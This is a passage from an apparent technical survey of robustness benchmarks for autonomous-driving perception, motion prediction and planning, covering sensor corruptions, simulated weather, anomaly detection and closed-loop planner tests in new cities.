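Sparse4D leads DETR3D by 12 points on clean images, but the lead disappears on corrupted ones. An engineer who looked only at resilience would choose DETR3D over SOLOFusion, even though SOLOFusion detects objects better on both clean and corrupted images.

SOLOFusion, which had the lowest mean corruption error, combines information from many earlier frames. Models that first estimate the depth of every pixel tended to be more fragile, because snow and darkness badly distorted those estimates. The BEVerse model in the table kept less than 13% of its score on clean data in the dark.

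Xie and colleagues also compared how much each corruption reduced performance with how much it changed the histogram of pixel values. Motion blur hardly changed the histogram but reduced performance a lot, while brightness and fog shifted the histogram but reduced performance the least. This is further evidence against monitors based on pixel histograms, such as the one Sikar and Garcez proposed.

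Models that combine cameras with lidar performed well when the images were bad but poorly when lidar data was lost. One of them, BEVFusion, scored 0.714 with both sensors and 0.680 with the camera images blacked out. When only the lidar points in a 90-degree sector ahead remained, its score fell to 0.334, below the 0.412 of a version trained on cameras alone. With no lidar points, every fusion model failed. A second sensor therefore may not serve as a backup, because the model may never have learned to work without the first.

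Bad camera data can also be worse than none. BEVFusion scored 0.679 with good lidar and darkened images, while a version trained on lidar alone scored 0.693.

General pre-training brought a modest gain when Xie and colleagues replaced BEVDet's image encoder with CLIP. With CLIP frozen, the clean score fell from 0.350 to 0.222. The best method first trained the detection layers on top of the frozen encoder and then tuned the whole model. It raised the clean score to 0.371 and the resilience rate from 58.5% to 61.2%.

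### Computed corruptions of lidar scans

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, so its faults differ from a camera's. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) alters scans from four datasets in eight ways, each at three severity levels. Three of the alterations imitate fog, snow and wet ground. The other five imitate motion blur, beams lost to dirt or insects on the sensor, crosstalk from other cars' lidars, incomplete echoes from dark vehicles, and a change to a lidar with fewer beams.

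The fog corruption follows physics more closely than a grey filter on a photograph does. An echo of strength $p$ from an object $r$ metres away weakens to

$$p\,e^{-2\alpha r},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the density of the fog and the factor 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre, an object at 40 metres returns 20% of its normal echo and one at 80 metres only 4%. The fog itself also reflects light. Where its echo is stronger than the object's, the simulation replaces the object's point with a false one from the fog.

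Robo3D scores 34 models with the same two formulas as RoboBEV, using a different baseline for each task. The models that flatten a scan into a two-dimensional image generally had higher corruption errors than those that divide the space into small cubes, or voxels.

The results also depend heavily on the dataset. On SemanticKITTI, the segmentation model GFNet had a corruption error, relative to the baseline, of 199% under crosstalk and 62% under motion blur. On nuScenes, the figures were 45% under crosstalk and 153% under motion blur. Kong and colleagues point out that the datasets use different lidars, and suggest that training on sparser scans makes a model less sensitive to local noise. A manufacturer that changes its lidar cannot rely on robustness scores measured with the old one.

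Robo3D never applies two corruptions at once, and it leaves out models that combine lidar with cameras (fusion models), so it doesn't test what happens in real snow, where both sensors get worse together. RoboBEV doesn't test that case either, because it leaves fog and snow out of its tests of fusion models.

### Simulated weather that changes during a drive

Real weather changes while a car is moving, which a photograph corrupted at a fixed severity can't show. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset made in the CARLA driving simulator that varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day, and the density of vehicles and pedestrians. Its discrete part contains 4,250 sequences of 50 seconds, each with constant conditions. Its continuous part contains 600 sequences in which conditions change gradually, for example from day to night, and then return to their starting state. Some of these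 are ten or a hundred times longer than the basic length, so researchers can study the speed of the change separately from its size.

The simulator labels every frame automatically, so the dataset can support 13 tasks. The table gives results for models trained only on clear daytime scenes and tested without adaptation.

| Task and measure | Clear day | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
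|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU (%) | 83.6 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Object detection, mAP (%) | 46.9 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Object tracking, MOTA (%) | 56.2 | 53.4 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 44.7 | 16.5 |
| Depth error, SILog (lower is better) | 9.6 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Pixel-motion error, pixels (lower is better) | 2.26 | 2.01 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 4.17 | 8.85 |

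Performance falls from day to dusk and again from dusk to night on every task, but whether fog or rain does more harm depends on the task. Fog reduces the detection score by 55% and rain reduces it by 12%. For segmentation, the losses are 25% in fog and 35% in rain. The dataset also varies traffic density, but these results do not cover it.

Sun and colleagues checked their results from simulation against BDD100K, a large dataset of real drives. For detection and segmentation, the same methods performed best in both, and performance declined in similar ways.

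The size of an effect can still differ greatly between SHIFT and BDD100K. One measure compared was the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. When a segmentation network's own class probabilities served as its confidence, the error on SHIFT rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.3% in rain, while on BDD100K it fell from 9.6% to 7.7%. At night the error was large on both, at 64.7% on SHIFT and 48.6% on BDD100K. SHIFT is therefore more useful for choosing between methods than for predicting how badly a method will fail on a real road.

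The continuous sequences are mainly useful for testing models that adapt as they drive, and a later section covers those experiments.

### Do computed corruptions predict real weather?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether computed corruptions predict how segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes perform in real weather. They scored each network on ACDC's real-weather images and on Cityscapes images altered with 15 standard computed corruptions, at severity level three of five. Across networks, the average score under corruption correlated with the ACDC score at 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They conclude that computed corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models.

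The results for individual conditions vary much more, and a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Computed snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867, even though the two look quite different to a person. Performance in computed fog had a correlation of only 0.349 with performance in real fog, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation between networks. Computed frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than computed fog did.

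The weakest match, at 0.270, was between the brightness corruption and real night. The comparison is a little unfair, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

The overall correlation may partly reflect general quality, because a better network tends to do better on any test. It also reflects only how the networks rank, not how much performance they lose. Two networks could rank in the same order on computed fog as in real fog, yet both fail in real fog at twice the predicted rate.

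Xie and colleagues tested whether training on computed corruptions improves detection on real roads, as it should if the corruptions resemble real conditions. They trained the FCOS3D detector on daytime drives from nuScenes, and its score fell from 0.387 by day to 0.085 at night. Adding computed corruptions to the training images raised the night score to 0.125. They present this as a 45.8% improvement, which is correct relative to the very low starting score, but it closes only 13% of the gap between day and night. In real rain, the score rose from 0.320 to 0.330.

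They also found that altered images and real bad-weather images have similar pixel histograms. This is weak evidence that the altered images are realistic, because their results showed that histograms are a poor indicator of harm.

Training on the corruptions has a much larger effect on scores on the benchmark itself. It raised BEVFormer's score in computed snow from 0.186 to 0.381 and its mean resilience rate from 60% to 74%. Xie and colleagues advise against this when RoboBEV is used as a test, because the model would already have seen the corruptions. A developer can reasonably use computed corruptions to screen candidate models and find weak points, but showing that a car can handle fog requires tests in real fog.

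### Objects absent from training

Segmentation networks can only assign classes from a fixed list, so they label an unknown object as something familiar. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that confidently labels a tiger as a person. The benchmark tests methods that give every pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on objects absent from the training data.

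Fishyscapes has three parts. In the Static part, Blum and colleagues pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes scenes. The Web part adds newly collected internet images every three months, so a method has to handle objects that were not available when its developers submitted it. Lost & Found contains real photographs of small hazards on the road, with 275 in its test set. It is a check on the other two, because a method could score well on pasted objects by detecting traces of the editing.

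*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses only real images. Its anomaly track has 100 images in which unknown objects can appear anywhere. Its obstacle track covers only the drivable area ahead.

Both benchmarks report two measures. One is average precision (AP), which summarises how well a method's scores rank anomalous pixels above ordinary ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the method flags. Suppose a method ranks ten frames by score, and the two that contain an anomaly come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so AP is the mean of the two, 0.75.

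The second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the alarm threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. Even a small rate can mean many false alarms. Fishyscapes Static has about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion ordinary ones. At 95% recall, a method flags 42.75 million anomalous pixels. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 90 million ordinary pixels, so about two in three alarms are false. At a rate of 0.04%, it flags 0.72 million ordinary pixels, and over 98% of its alarms are correct.

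*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its method with earlier ones on SegmentMeIfYouCan. All figures below are percentages from that comparison.

| Method and year | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.10 | 40.80 | 5.00 | 12.70 |
| RbA (2023) | 90.90 | 11.60 | 91.80 | 0.50 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.33 | 1.98 | 93.20 | 0.20 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.92 | 4.90 | 95.29 | 0.07 |
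| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.60 | 7.70 | 94.50 | 0.05 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.88 | 54.33 | 88.90 | 0.30 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 |

Most of the progress came between 2022 and 2024. LARAD builds on DINOv2, a vision foundation model (a large network trained on general images for use in many tasks). LARAD leads UNO by 0.26 points of average precision on the anomaly track, which is too little to mean much on 100 images. Its false-positive rate is slightly higher than UNO's.

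Results on Fishyscapes also differ by dataset. LARAD reaches an average precision of 97.97% on the pasted objects in Static but 77.81% on the real hazards in Lost & Found, where its FPR95 is 11.58%. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the very small, isolated objects in Lost & Found, because their method relies on the layout around an object. PixOOD, which did poorly on the anomaly track, scores 93.55% on Lost & Found. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.12% there, with an FPR95 of 0.06%. It also uses a foundation model, but Mu and colleagues consider such multi-stage systems too slow for a car. A foundation model helps some methods, but none of these leads on every dataset.

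Mu and colleagues also object that a detector trained on pasted objects may learn to look for unusual textures and ignore familiar things in dangerous places, such as a rubbish bin in the lane instead of on the pavement. They therefore made over 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road.

Counting pixels also favours large objects. Suppose a test set contains a nearby cow of 100,000 pixels and ten distant objects of 500 pixels each. A method that finds only the cow reaches 95.2% pixel recall while missing ten of the eleven hazards. For this reason, *OoDDINO* also reports measures that count whole objects, based on how much each predicted region overlaps a real object.

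*CODA* (2022) tests detectors that draw boxes around objects, using 1,500 real driving scenes. Each scene has an average of four unusual objects, such as a dog crossing the street, and the objects span more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Mean average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how well a box must fit. These detectors failed partly because they learn to find only a fixed list of road users, but an open-world detector, built to find objects outside its list, was also unreliable.

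## Benchmarks for prediction and planning under shift

Researchers score a motion-prediction model by comparing its forecasts with the paths that vehicles later took. They evaluate planners either open-loop or closed-loop.

### Motion prediction in new cities

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian technology company Yandex. A model receives five seconds of traffic and a detailed map, and predicts where the vehicles will go in the next five seconds. All the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted part of the final test set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes precipitation. The scenes are labelled by place and weather, but these labels are only for analysing results, and the model does not receive them.

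The baseline models imitate recorded drivers and propose up to five future paths for a vehicle. The minimum average displacement error is the mean distance between the true path and the closest proposal. For an ensemble of five behaviour-cloning networks, this error rose by about 30%, from 0.78 metres in familiar scenes to 1.01 metres in shifted ones, and the error at the end of the path rose by 39%. Both measures overstate how well the models would perform on the road, because the closest proposal can be identified only once the true path is known.

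The suite also uses a retention curve to test whether a model is uncertain where it is wrong. The curve starts at the mean error over all scenes. It then plots the mean error that remains as correct answers replace the model's predictions, starting with the most uncertain, as if a human took over those cases. A smaller area under the curve is better.

Suppose a model's errors in four scenes are 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, a mean of 2. If its uncertainty ranks the scenes perfectly, the mean error falls to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0, and the area under the curve is 0.69. If its uncertainty is uninformative, the mean error falls in a straight line on average, and the area is 1, half the starting error. But a model with a mean error of 1 metre and uninformative uncertainty has an area of 0.5, which is better (lower) than both. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the area can depend more on accuracy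 than on uncertainty, so they add a second curve that measures how well uncertainty separates predictions with an acceptably small error from the rest.

On the full test set, the behaviour-cloning ensemble had a mean error of 1.08 metres when its proposals were weighted by confidence. The area under its error-retention curve was 0.26, compared with 0.54 for uninformative uncertainty, so the ensemble's uncertainty was a good guide to its worst predictions. But it barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. A random shifted scene received a higher uncertainty than a random familiar scene 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about other drivers' intentions may be so high everywhere that it masks the effect of a new city.

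A planner could use such an estimate to leave more room around a particular car, but the estimate would not show an operator that the fleet has entered conditions it was never trained for.

### Three shifts from one dataset

When city and weather change together, it is unclear which one hurt performance. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reused about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described each by a single property and held out 15% of them according to that property. It then trained four transformer-based prediction models of different sizes on the rest.

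The BackgroundAgents benchmark uses human labels to identify road users that do not influence the car. Its test set consists of the scenes with the most such road users, and the researchers delete these road users from the scenes. Ideally, the deletions should not change a model's predictions.

EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, for instance those in which several vehicles' manoeuvres cross the car's intended path.

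Environments converts each road map into a graph, summarises its structure as a list of numbers and sorts the maps into ten clusters. The most distinct clusters become the test set. They contain simple roads, mainly long straight corridors, while the training scenes are more varied and include complex junctions.

The table gives the change in final displacement error between familiar and held-out scenes, calculated from the closest of six predicted paths. The Naive model is a small network that receives only the past path of the vehicle it predicts, with no map and no other road users. The quality and stability columns are averages over the three benchmarks.

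| Model | Parameters | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 million | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 million | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% | 2.24 | 0.99 |

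With an ordinary random split, the same errors changed by about 1% or less. The Naive model never receives bystanders, so deleting them cannot explain its 12.3% rise in error on BackgroundAgents. The held-out scenes must be harder in other ways, which could account for about half of the other models' rise in error. On Environments, the Naive model improved slightly while every model that uses the map got worse. This suggests that the models with maps had learned to use them in a way that did not carry over to simpler roads.

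Collision rates sometimes moved in the opposite direction from displacement error. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path. On EgoSafeShift, the average final error rose by 11%, the least of the three benchmarks, but the average collision rate rose by 26%. On BackgroundAgents, the collision rate fell by 22%, perhaps only because there were fewer road users to collide with. Wayformer, the most accurate model, had a collision rate of 6.0% in the random split, compared with 4.8% for the Naive model.

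The last two columns of the table use the same formula with different reference scores. For each error measure $m$, the score takes the ratio of the reference error to the model's own error in familiar and held-out scenes, combines the two as a geometric mean, and then averages over the measures $\mathcal{M}$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m_{\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{held-out}}}{m_{\text{held-out}}}}.$$

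The quality score compares a model with the Naive model, and the stability score compares it with its own performance on a random split. The stability score can hide a loss on held-out scenes. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's final error was 2.11 metres in familiar scenes and 2.36 in held-out ones, compared with 2.31 and 2.33 on a random split. Dividing the random-split errors by the first pair gives ratios of 1.09 and 0.99, and their geometric mean of 1.04 looks like an improvement. The familiar scenes had become easier once the dangerous ones were removed, and this outweighed the small loss on the held-out scenes. The percentage gap should therefore be reported alongside the stability score.

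Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The recordings contain no weather information, and the other road users never respond to a prediction.

### Planners in German cities

nuPlan is a benchmark that tests planners in closed-loop simulation built from recorded traffic. The planners receive a map and a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. With no camera images involved, any failure belongs to planning. Val14, a standard nuPlan validation set of 1,118 scenarios, comes from the same regions as the training data.

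An earlier benchmark, interPlan, adds rare and difficult situations to this framework, but it has only 80 handmade cases. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set by converting drone recordings into nuPlan's format. Its 1,182 scenarios come from Sindelfingen (490), Stuttgart (206), Munich (205), San Francisco (180) and Berlin (101). They contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than Val14, along with unfamiliar layouts such as car parks. A drone also records people whom a parked van would have hidden from a car's sensors. A simulation built from the car's own recording would omit these people, so a planner that took a different path could drive through the space they occupied without penalty.

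In each scenario, Canevaro and colleagues replaced one recorded car with the planner under test for 15 seconds. They kept only scenarios in which the original drive, when replayed, caused no collision, stayed in the drivable area and made progress. None of the planners was trained on data from the new cities.

The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, rule-following and comfort. A serious safety violation sets a scenario's score to zero. In the last column, the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles. In the other columns, these vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does.

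| Planner | Method | Val14 | New cities | Free of at-fault collisions | Progress relative to human | New cities, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | none | 96.39 | 90.71 | 100.00% | 99.13% | 71.63 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 89.25% | 50.21% | 49.95 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 86.04% | 36.22% | 49.44 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 88.98% | 39.14% | 63.03 |
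| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 78.93% | 48.65% | 49.39 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 89.25% | 83.29% | 70.27 |

On Val14, four of the five planners are within four points of one another. In the new cities, CaRL leads the next best planner by 24.5 points. CaRL and PDM-Closed each cause a collision in about one scenario in nine, and they differ mostly in progress. PDM-Closed often stops and stays stopped, for example behind a parked vehicle that it could pass only by using the opposite lane.

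The overall scores also depend heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenarios. CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 46 points there but by less than one point in Munich. PLUTO scores only 12 in Sindelfingen. If each city counted equally, PLUTO would average 47 and Diffusion Planner 33, although their overall scores in the table are almost equal.

Scores also depend on how other traffic behaves. With reactive vehicles, PLUTO's score rises by 26 points and CaRL's lead over the next best planner shrinks to seven points. The recorded human driver's score drops to 72 in this mode, because a replay cannot respond when simulated traffic departs from the original recording.

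Canevaro and colleagues loosened several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities. A car may stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and the minimum time to collision falls from 1 second to 0.5. They changed the limits because the original ones penalised human drivers for safe manoeuvres, and the drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65. Looser limits can only raise a score, so they cannot have caused the planners' losses, and the planners would have scored even lower under the original limits. But 3 metres is nearly the width of a lane, so a planner could drive onto a pavement with people on it without breaking this limit. The safety figures may therefore be too generous.

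CaRL may have done well because its training reward resembled the benchmark's score, rather than because of general driving skill. Both combine progress, safety and comfort, while the imitation planners learned only to match human drivers. This resemblance is unlikely to be the full explanation, because PDM-Closed also pursues goals similar to the metric and still lost almost half its score. CaRL also learned by trial and error and trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues say that separating the effects of reward design, closed-loop training and policy flexibility remains an open problem. An informative test would train the same network by imitation and by reinforcement, then score both with a measure that neither was trained to optimise.

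### Noise in steering and acceleration

The benchmark's second track deliberately creates state-distribution drift. It disturbs the planner's acceleration and steering-rate commands, so the car ends up slightly off its planned position. The planner then has to correct the error before it compounds.

One disturbance is jitter, a new random error drawn from a normal distribution at every step. At the highest setting, the error's standard deviation is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second for steering. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

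The other is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each error carries over into the next, as in a steady crosswind or with misaligned wheels:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the error added to a command at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh random number and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The term with $\theta$, which equals 2 per second, pulls the error back towards zero. Without fresh noise, an error would shrink to 37% of its size in half a second. Canevaro and colleagues used the same values of $\sigma$ for both disturbances, but the long-run standard deviation of this process is only about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$, or half of $\sigma$, so the correlated errors are typically smaller than the jitter at any given moment. They still reduced every planner's score more than the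 jitter did, because they push the car the same way for several steps.

The table shows the effect of the highest settings with replayed traffic.

| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, jitter | Val14, correlated noise | New cities, no noise | New cities, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
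| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in its lane. Diffusion Planner and the other imitation planners had trained on artificially displaced positions, but this did not prevent the drift. CaRL's random exploration during training probably took it to many off-centre positions from which it had to recover. DAgger can give an imitation learner similar experience.

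PDM-Closed has no training distribution, yet correlated noise lowered its Val14 score by 22 points. Some of the loss in every row must therefore come from the disturbance itself rather than from unfamiliar positions.

Canevaro and colleagues also conclude that noise compounds the difficulty of the new cities. Adding noise does lower scores further there, but by less than on Val14. Correlated noise lowers Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on Val14 and by only seven in the new cities. The drop may be smaller because a scenario that already scores zero cannot lose more points, and because a 3-metre limit on leaving the drivable area allows considerable drift.

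### Paired routes and blocked roads

A planner given a perfect object list does not have to recognise objects such as hay bales. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead tests complete driving systems, most of them camera-based, in the CARLA simulator. Existing CARLA benchmarks mostly reuse training scenarios, so a system can do well by memorising them.

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, about 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the same location and traffic but adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, a deer may replace a pedestrian crossing the road, or a parked car may stand at an odd angle. Some changes, such as a picture of a child on a bus stop, should not affect how the car drives.

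The table shows the share of routes that each system completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
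| SimLingo | one camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based expert) | exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative drop, despite having perfect perception.

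Gerstenecker and colleagues further analysed the four strongest learned systems using the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which accounts for infractions. This measure fell by an average of only 7% when the system had to brake or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, but by 34% when it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle and 54% when it needed a kind of behaviour that was rare in training.

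One such behaviour is waiting at a blocked road. Trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car only has to stop until they disappear. PlanT 2.0 was given the obstacles' exact positions, but its score fell by 70%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed. Every obstacle in training had been passable, so these systems had no examples of waiting for one to go away.

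In the painted-wall test, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four systems' scores fell from nearly 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its plan to follow the road in the photograph and correctly reported a vehicle shown there. The picture alone cannot explain these failures, because one of the walls showed only bricks, and TransFuser++ had a lidar that measured the distance to the wall regardless of what was printed on it.

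Tests at construction sites exposed the shortcuts most precisely. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard site and zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ scored 33 on the standard site and zero when they removed the main sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved round a single letterbox on the centre line, although it was not in the way, apparently because its position resembled that of a cone. The system had associated cones with a lane change without learning that the aim was to avoid the obstacle.

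PDMLite-F2D shows that the routes are solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended this expert to handle their new scenarios, so its success is not evidence that rules generalise. It also uses the simulator's exact state, whereas a system with one camera may not have enough information to solve every route.

The pairing has a weakness in the behaviour category, because the familiar version of a route with a blocked road, a wall or pedestrians walking in the lane is the same road with no obstacle. The drop therefore reflects both the novelty of the obstacle and the greater difficulty of the task. A familiar obstacle that required the same wait would have made a cleaner comparison, but standard CARLA training includes hardly any such obstacles.

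Relative changes are also unreliable for the weak systems. UniAD's score for steering round obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only to 13 out of 100.

### The same street in different weather

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the navdream benchmark, built to measure the effect of appearance alone. The team used Flux, an image-generating model, to redraw 2,304 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM planning dataset in ten styles each, while keeping the position of every object almost unchanged. The styles include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, light dust and motion blur, as well as a vintage photograph and the toy-like look of CARLA. The human driver's recorded path is the reference in every style.

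The planner proposes one path per scene, and its score is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} S_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averages}} w_m S_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averages}} w_m}.$$

The penalties cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and disobeying traffic lights. The weighted average covers factors such as progress and comfort. The penalties multiply this average, so a plan that leaves the drivable area can score zero however comfortable it is.

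Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of planner. LTF calculates a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large fixed set. They tested each planner in its original form, with extra training on five of the redrawn styles, and with its image encoder replaced by DINOv3, a vision foundation model whose weights stayed fixed during training on driving data. All tests used the other five styles.

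| Planner | Version | Original images | Redrawn images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | original | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| LTF | extra styles in training | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | original | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | extra styles in training | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
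| GTRS-Dense | original | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | extra styles in training | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

The share of plans that left the drivable area rose from 7.6% to 12.5% for the original LTF and from 6.0% to 6.4% with frozen DINOv3 features.

Freezing the encoder seems to matter more than the choice of encoder. With a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF scored 86.4 on the original images whether the encoder was frozen or adjusted during training. On the redrawn images, it scored 84.5 with the frozen encoder and 79.9 with the adjusted one. Training on ordinary driving images apparently made the encoder rely on details that the new styles changed.

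Frozen features did much worse in the RoboBEV tests, where freezing CLIP greatly lowered a detector's score even on clean images. The layers between the encoder and the planner may be part of the reason. In navdream's tests on ordinary images, a simple two-layer adapter scored 81.4 and a deeper one with a convolutional stage scored 86.6. The tasks also differ, because a detector has to locate each object exactly.

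Wang and colleagues describe their method as an effective solution to appearance shift, and the evidence for steering is good. But the human drove each scene in its original weather, so the benchmark still rewards normal progress after the scene is changed to show heavy snow. A planner that rightly slowed down would lose points. Flux also changes only the images, so the tyres grip as before, and a pedestrian who should be hidden by the snowfall is still faintly visible.

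Robust features help less when the scene itself is difficult. On navhard, a set of difficult recorded and synthetic scenes, the DINOv3 versions scored between 30 and 47. For LTF and GTRS-Dense, training on extra styles gave almost identical scores.

### What the training method explains

Imitation learners lose performance in all these suites, but the loss depends strongly on what changes. Redrawing the street lowered the three navdream planners' scores by 6% to 10%. In the new cities, PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner lost around 60% of their scores. The scoring systems are too different for an exact comparison, but Fail2Drive shows a similar contrast within one suite, where unfamiliar behaviour reduced performance several times as much as unfamiliar appearance.

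The case for reinforcement learning rests on one planner, CaRL. It had the highest score in the new cities and the smallest drop in score under noise, but it received an object list as input and was scored with a metric close to its reward. Fail2Drive did not include CaRL. Whatever its training method, a policy might also fail at a blocked road if its simulator contained no such obstacles where it could practise waiting.

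Rule-based planners work well in situations that their designers foresaw. PDMLite-F2D handled hay bales because engineers had extended it for the benchmark, while PDM-Closed had no such extension in Sindelfingen and mostly stood still. Standing still is safer than driving into people, but a robotaxi that blocks a junction also creates hazards.

Language-model pretraining brought no consistent benefit on Fail2Drive. Of all the systems tested, Orion had the smallest relative drop and SimLingo the second largest, though both use a language model. Orion was also much weaker on familiar routes. When pedestrians walked in the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases and often described a car or cyclist that was not there, following phrases from its training.

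Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, measured how this generated text affects SimLingo's driving. They ran each route of Bench2Drive, a standard CARLA benchmark, repeatedly with and without the text. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Adding a small network that decides in each frame whether to generate text raised the success rate from 67% to 76%. These were familiar kinds of route, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to shift. It also doesn't show whether pretraining on language improves the system's internal features, since those remain when the text is switched off.

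### Recognition and adaptation in the scoring

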